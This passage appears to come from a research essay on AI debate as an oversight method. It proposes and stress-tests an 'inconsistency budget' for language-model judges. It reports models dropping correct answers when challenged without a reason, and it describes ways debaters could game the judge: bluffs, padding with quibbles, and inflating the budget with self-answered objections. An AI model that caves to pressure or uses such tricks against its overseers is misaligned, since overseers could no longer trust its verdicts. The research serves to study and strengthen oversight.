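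The effect was much larger when the model was already undecided. Given the confident opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 25.5 points on average, but by 91.7 points on the ten questions where its answers had been most evenly divided. This is worrying for debate, which is meant for questions that the judge finds hard. Moral questions have no answer key, so these shifts don't show that the model gave up right answers. On arithmetic problems, where the right answers are known, one model recalculated and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any working.

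The timing of an objection also affects whether a model accepts it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight older models a rival answer, which was wrong in about half of the cases. The models accepted the rival answer more often when a user raised it after they had answered than when they compared both answers side by side. Detailed reasoning made them more likely to accept it, even when its conclusion was wrong. A judge who gives a provisional verdict and then hears another objection is in a riskier position than one who reads a finished transcript, which is closer to the side-by-side comparison.

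Other judges can exert similar pressure. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate after giving each a true or false background belief. Minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while minority judges with the false belief switched to the right answer in 17.7%. In panels of seven judges with varied personas, each using a model picked at random from a pool of five, minority judges gave up the right answer in 11.1% of cases and switched to it in 27.8%.

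### Which errors a tolerance rule could change

An inconsistency budget would help most with challenges that give no reason. "Are you sure?" is not an argument, so the attack graph would either omit it or give it a tiny weight. But the verdict would have to come from the graph, because the budget would have no effect if the judge answered again after the challenge.

A budget could also disregard the quibble about real and complex numbers, though the ordinary judge already did this most of the time. Objections to skipped steps are harder to weight, because they deserve a low weight if the final answer is right and a high one if the missing step hides a mistake. To set the weight, the judge would have to tell these cases apart, and a judge who could do that would hardly need the critic.

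Persuasive wording would still cause errors, because whoever assigns the weights also reads the objections. Jargon could push the weight of a petty objection above β, or make a weak reply look strong. Scoring a plain restatement might reduce this problem, but the restatement would have to keep the objection's meaning.

An inconsistency budget does not help against bluffs, which are false objections that would be serious if true. Misreading the question would be as serious as the cracked beam, so an honest scorer who cannot check whether the solver did so should give the objection a high weight. A budget large enough to let the judge disregard it would also let the judge disregard the crack. A bluff instead needs a reply that shows it to be false, as R does for O3, and the solver can make one in the rebuttal turn.

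A budget cannot correct a missed objection either. It only removes attacks, so under credulous acceptance it can't turn a wrongly accepted claim into a rejected one. It could even undo the benefit that Elasky and colleagues found if the scorer gave low weights to the objections that had exposed wrong answers.

The human results give a rough idea of the trade-off. A tolerance rule that made judges in the three debate groups slower to abandon their first answers could have saved at most the 25 right answers they lost. If it had also prevented more than 25 of their 58 corrections, it would have made the judges less accurate.

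## Giving a debate judge a budget: a worked design and its failures

Several recent systems use language models to build or score attack graphs, and some ignore weak attacks. No published judge or fact-checker based on a language model seems to use an inconsistency budget, though *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which is about crowdsourced fact-checking, describes the idea in its survey of earlier research.

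### Existing systems with a similar rule

The closest system to a debate judge with a budget is CHAL, which *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) introduces for debates on questions such as whether free will exists. A model called the adjudicator scores each criticism and the reply to it between 0 and 1, using a weighted average of a logic score and an ethics score. The adjudicator upholds the criticism only if it outscores the reply by at least a margin τ. If neither side leads by that much, the point stays unresolved.

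This margin compares the quality of the two statements, not the importance of the criticism. A trivial criticism such as "The report misspells an engineer's name" could easily win by more than τ, because it is true and has no good rebuttal. The verdicts also depended on the adjudicator's values. An empiricist debater did best when the adjudicator scored logic alone or logic and ethics together, but the supernaturalist opponent did best, with similar arguments, when the adjudicator scored ethics alone.

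*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies Dung's grounded procedure to negotiations between language models about what a piece of software should do. When two requirements come from separate negotiations, a model checks whether they conflict, and the attack enters the graph only if the model is at least 85% confident. No such attack met this threshold in the main experiment. The threshold would not exclude trivial objections, because a model can be certain that two requirements conflict even when the conflict hardly matters.

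*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can supply attack weights. Six models rated how strongly each argument in a debate attacks every other, and a formula turned each model's ratings into a ranking of the arguments. The average rank correlation between models was 0.62, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.31 to 0.34 when the models ranked the arguments directly. However, in one debate, the six models' graphs looked quite different when only attacks rated above 0.6 were kept. The models agreed fairly well on which attacks were stronger, but less well on which were strong enough to count, and a budget depends on the latter.

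### A rule for the judge

The following rule is a new construction, intended to show what a budget would involve in practice. Nobody has tested it on real debates.

1. Before the debate, the developer fixes the budget β and a safety margin m. In the examples below, β = 2 and m = 3.
2. After the debate, a clerk who is not one of the debaters arranges the arguments as a tree. The claim C is at the root, and every other argument attacks exactly one argument.
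3. A scorer, who is not a debater either, rates how much each attack would count against its target if the attacking argument were true.
4. The judge computes cost(C) with the tree recursion. If it is more than β, C loses.
5. Otherwise, the judge deletes the attacks that make up cost(C) and computes how much more weight somebody would have to disregard to overturn C. If this is at least m, C wins. If not, the judge asks for another round of debate on the weakest reply.

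C falls as soon as one of its remaining attackers is accepted, so the number in step 5 is

margin(C) = the least cost(u), over all remaining attackers u of C

In the bridge dispute, cost(C) is 2, for the misspelt name and the old photograph. That leaves O3, the cracked beam, as C's only attacker. Accepting O3 would mean disregarding R's attack on it, which has weight 7, so the margin is 7 and C wins. If R were only the rumour of weight 0.1, the margin would be 0.1, and the judge would ask for better evidence that the beam is new.

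The scorer must be independent because a debater would rate all its own objections as fatal. In the example software of *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), the agent that writes an argument also sets its score, which would be a bad arrangement for a zero-sum debate.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, offer a better model. They collected 951 critiques of short argumentative texts and rated each for centrality (how much the point under attack matters to the text) and strength (how well the critique attacks that point). They advise using only the product of the two, because it is often unclear which of them a fault belongs under. A critique of the misspelt name would score high on strength but close to zero on centrality, so its weight would rightly be low.

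Even expert ratings can fall on both sides of the threshold. Four people rated one critique of an argument for approval voting, and the products ranged from 0.21 to 0.34. With β = 0.3, a judge could disregard the critique under two of these ratings but not the other two. Rating a short text and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes, which is too slow for the many debates needed in training. A language model is faster but can be badly wrong. In one example, Claude Opus 4 gave a strength of 0.9 to a critique that three experts had rated between 0 and 0.1.

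### Quibbles that use up the budget

With β = 2, the opponent needs to point out only one more spelling mistake to raise cost(C) to 3 and win. If the judge uses the maximum weight instead of the sum, extra spelling mistakes make no difference, but ten loose bolts also count no more than one.

The best repair is to add the joint rating suggested earlier to the rule. The judge uses the maximum to pick out the objections light enough to disregard, and the scorer then rates them together, once. C stands if the joint rating is about 1, as it should be for ten misspelt names, and falls if it is 8, as it might be for ten loose bolts. The scorer needn't rate smaller groups, because another true objection can't make the bridge safer, so the full set should weigh at least as much as any group within it.

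The scorer must now spot a dangerous combination in a list that the opponent has an incentive to pad. If the ten bolts are scattered among a hundred spelling mistakes, the scorer may miss them. A long list of harmless mistakes may also look damning. The judge would therefore still have to limit the length of the objections, as Kenton and colleagues did in their maths experiment.

Some evidence suggests that a judge would lose little by disregarding minor objections. *PRISM* (2026), a test of human and AI peer reviewers, found that every flaw the reviewers invented was minor. But nobody rewarded those reviewers for winning an argument, and the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained against a weak judge invented serious flaws.

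### A gap that looks small

Suppose C is the claim that a long mathematical proof is valid. The opponent points out that one step divides by a number that nobody can show is nonzero. The scorer gives this attack a weight of 1 because it affects only one line out of several hundred. With β = 2, the judge disregards the attack and accepts an invalid proof.

Missing steps are especially easy to underrate, because the text that remains may contain nothing false. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test that planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was too easy for the AI reviewers, and making good ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The test measured whether reviewers noticed the errors, not how serious they considered them, but a missing step that is hard to notice is probably also hard to weigh.

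Using an existing severity scale does not solve the problem. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), in which several language models assess a piece of reasoning, grades flaws as neutral (0), minor (1), major (2) or fatal (3). The grades depend on what a model trained on the reasoning would learn from it. A single arithmetic slip or an omitted constraint is only major, because the model would not learn a false general rule from it. A judge with β = 2 could therefore disregard one such error, even though it could invalidate a proof.

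A stricter rule would prevent this by having the clerk mark every step the conclusion depends on and forbidding the judge to disregard attacks on those steps. Nearly every step in a proof would be marked, so the budget would cover little more than complaints about presentation. But harmless gaps would again be enough to defeat a proof. Mathematicians routinely leave out steps that a reader can fill in with a line of algebra, and the defender would have to fill in each one the opponent mentions.

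Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, go further with another form of the stability requirement, which lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the debater says that exactly 50 do. One bad paper would change the answer, so the debater loses even if all 50 papers are sound. A proof split all at once into many necessary steps would fail in the same way.

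### A budget spent on a reply

The judge may also spend the budget deep in the tree, where a small deletion can cancel a large objection. Consider another dispute about the bridge:

- O: "a survey found a crack in the main beam" attacks C with weight 9.
- R: "a contractor has welded the crack" attacks O with weight 8.
- P: "nobody has inspected the weld" attacks R with weight 1.

P is true and nobody answers it. The scorer gives it a low weight because it hardly counts against the statement that a contractor welded the crack. Under Dung's procedure, P removes R, so O survives and C is rejected. Under the budget, the judge can disregard P and accept R, so cost(C) = min(9, 1) = 1. The margin is 8, the weight of R's attack on O. C passes both tests, so the lorry crosses even though nobody has checked the weld.

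A simple fix is to let the judge disregard only direct attacks on C. That raises cost(C) to 9, and C loses. But the opponent can then use spelling mistakes to attack replies instead of C. In the original dispute, suppose the invoice for the new beam misspells the supplier's name, and the opponent uses this against R. The judge can't disregard the objection, so R is defeated, O3 stands and cost(C) rises from 2 to 8. This is the original problem again, except that it now affects the reply instead of the claim.

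The scorer would do better to rate each attack by its effect on C rather than on its immediate target. The missing inspection might then get 8 and the misspelt supplier name 1, and the judge can safely disregard only the second. But the scorer then has to follow the whole chain of arguments from each attack back to the claim, which is the work debate is meant to spare the judge by reducing a large question to one small step.

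### A budget that grows with the debate

Long debates contain more quibbles, so a developer might set β as a share of the total attack weight instead of a fixed number. Suppose the share is 10% and nobody has replaced the cracked beam. O1, O2 and O3 are all unanswered, so the total weight is 8, β is 0.8 and cost(C) is 8. C correctly loses because its cost exceeds β.

The defender now invents four objections to its own claim and answers each one. Each objection attacks C with weight 9, and each reply also has weight 9. The objections add nothing to cost(C) because they all have replies. But the total weight rises by 72, to 80, so β rises to 8 and C wins. The margin is 9, so the safety check doesn't help.

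CHAL has a similar weakness. It scores a debater's overall position by multiplying the average strength of its n claims by n/(n + 1), to reward broad positions. One claim of strength 0.9 gives a score of 0.45. If the debater adds two claims of strength 0.6 each, the average drops to 0.7 but the score rises to about 0.53.

The obvious repair is to fix β as a number before the debate, and the developer can choose it from past debates whose right outcome is known. *LabourCrew* (2026), which describes a system for questions of labour law, sets its threshold for accepting claims in this way. Adapted to a budget, the method takes n debates about false claims and finds the share F(β) that the judge would accept at each β. The developer then picks the largest β for which

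n/(n + 1) · F(β) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable rate of false acceptances. With 99 debates and α = 5%, the judge may accept at most four of the false claims. If future debates are like the past ones, the expected rate is then no more than 5%.

A fixed β brings back the difficulty with long debates, because the combined weight of many quibbles against a sound claim can exceed it. The guarantee also fails once the debaters learn to exploit the judge, since their debates will no longer resemble the ones the developer used to set β.

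### Three other remedies

Instead of using weights, the judge could ask of each objection, "If this is true, does it change the conclusion?" A misspelt name doesn't, but a possible division by zero in the proof and an unchecked weld do. The same question works for both the proof and the weld because it is directly about the conclusion. The judge still has to ask it about all the minor objections taken together, or they will overlook the loose bolts.

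Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, use a question of this kind to improve AI reviews of research papers. Their system first checks whether a criticism is valid, then treats it as major only if resolving it could affect a principal claim, a central result or the credibility of the main evaluation. In a test on 271 papers, the share of reviews that kept an unjustified or overstated major criticism fell from 15.5% to 8.1%, without a rise in missed major problems. For a comparison system that used about as much computation to look for more criticisms, the share was 17.3%.

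This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the relevance question contributed, because the system also checked every criticism against the text of the paper. The judges that measured the errors were themselves language models.

The wording of the question matters too. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a criticism *could* change a claim. The old photograph could, though it probably *would* not. A judge who asks "would" instead of "could" will reject fewer sound claims but accept more false ones. Choosing between the two words therefore has much the same effect as setting β, though a person may find the wording easier to understand.

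The defender could also concede an objection and argue that it is immaterial, for example by saying that a name is misspelt but this has no bearing on the load. The opponent may reply, so the judge hears both sides on relevance instead of relying on a scorer who hears neither. One concession can cover a hundred spelling mistakes, so the opponent loses much of the advantage of being able to produce them easily. A dishonest defender could say the same of a cracked pin, but the opponent would need only one turn to explain that the bridge depends on that pin.

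Letting defenders accept a fact but deny that it matters seems more promising than a budget when the judge can follow the argument about relevance, although direct evidence is lacking. Defenders in CHAL can refute, concede or defer, but they have no separate move for this. The experiments varied the adjudicator, the debaters and the topic, but not the available replies.

Graded scores are the usual choice in fact-checking. *MArgE* (2025) describes ArgLLMs, a method in which a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and a formula combines their strengths into a score. The claim counts as true if the score is at least 0.5. If the claim also starts at 0.5, a single trivial objection makes it count as false unless a supporting argument offsets the objection. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) starts claims at 0.5 but adds a third verdict, "uncertain".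 A small objection can then leave a sound claim undecided instead of false, but the claim is still not accepted.

The formula can also shrink the difference between trivial and serious objections. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, an argument with no attackers or supporters gets a final strength between 0.50 and 0.73, even though initial scores range from 0 to 1. An objection that the scorer considers worthless therefore has more than two thirds the strength of the most serious one.

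### An experiment with planted objections

An experiment could measure how often a budget leads the judge to accept a sound claim it would otherwise have rejected, and how often it leads the judge to accept a false one. The researchers would start with 100 sound proofs and make a flawed copy of each by replacing a necessary step with a false one and deleting the lines that reveal the mistake. Each debate would be about the claim that the proof works, apart from routine details.

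Each debate contains one main objection about a gap. In a flawed proof the gap is fatal, and in a sound proof a reader could fill it in a line. The researchers word the two objections alike, so that the scorer can't rely on tone. They then vary the debates as follows:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Proof | sound, flawed |
| Added trivial objections | none, two, ten |
| Target of the main objection | the claim, a reply that the claim depends on |

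With 100 pairs of proofs, this gives 1,200 debates. Mathematicians would have to confirm that each gap is correctly labelled fatal or harmless. *FLAWS* (2025), which used language models to insert errors into 713 papers, warns that some of those errors may not be valid.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a similar design, with one clean copy of each paper and three containing subtle, clear or blatant errors. Its severity grades are comparable only within one type of error, so a blatant citation error and a blatant mathematical error may not be equally easy to detect. The experiment on budgets would need a check for the same problem, because a budget requires all objections to be weighted on one scale.

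The scorer rates each attack once, and the researchers can then compute the verdict for every β from the same ratings. With the safety margin m set to zero, they would plot two curves against β:

- **False rejections:** the share of sound proofs that the judge rejects.
- **False acceptances:** the share of flawed proofs that the judge accepts.

As β increases, the first curve never rises and the second never falls. A budget is useful if both curves are low over some range of β and adding ten trivial objections doesn't change that range. The summed budget would probably fail this test, because ten trivial objections can again outweigh a fatal one.

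The same debates should go to an ordinary judge, a judge who asks the relevance question and one who uses graded scores. To test concessions, the researchers would add a turn in which the defender can make them. The debates should also go to a judge who is simply told to be slower to reject, because a budget might reduce false rejections just by making the judge more lenient. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that some language-model overseers rejected far more correct recommendations as they received more detailed records of how a recommendation had been checked. For one Qwen model, the rate rose from 58% to 96%. The models had become readier to reject, though they could still tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. To show a benefit beyond leniency, the budget would have to produce fewer false acceptances than the judge told to be slower to reject, at the same rate of false rejections.

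Finally, the researchers should train the debaters against the rule and measure both curves again. The opponent would have an incentive to exaggerate quibbles, and the defender to play down fatal gaps. The developer should choose β from the curves measured after training, because debates between trained debaters are closest to the ones the judge will face.
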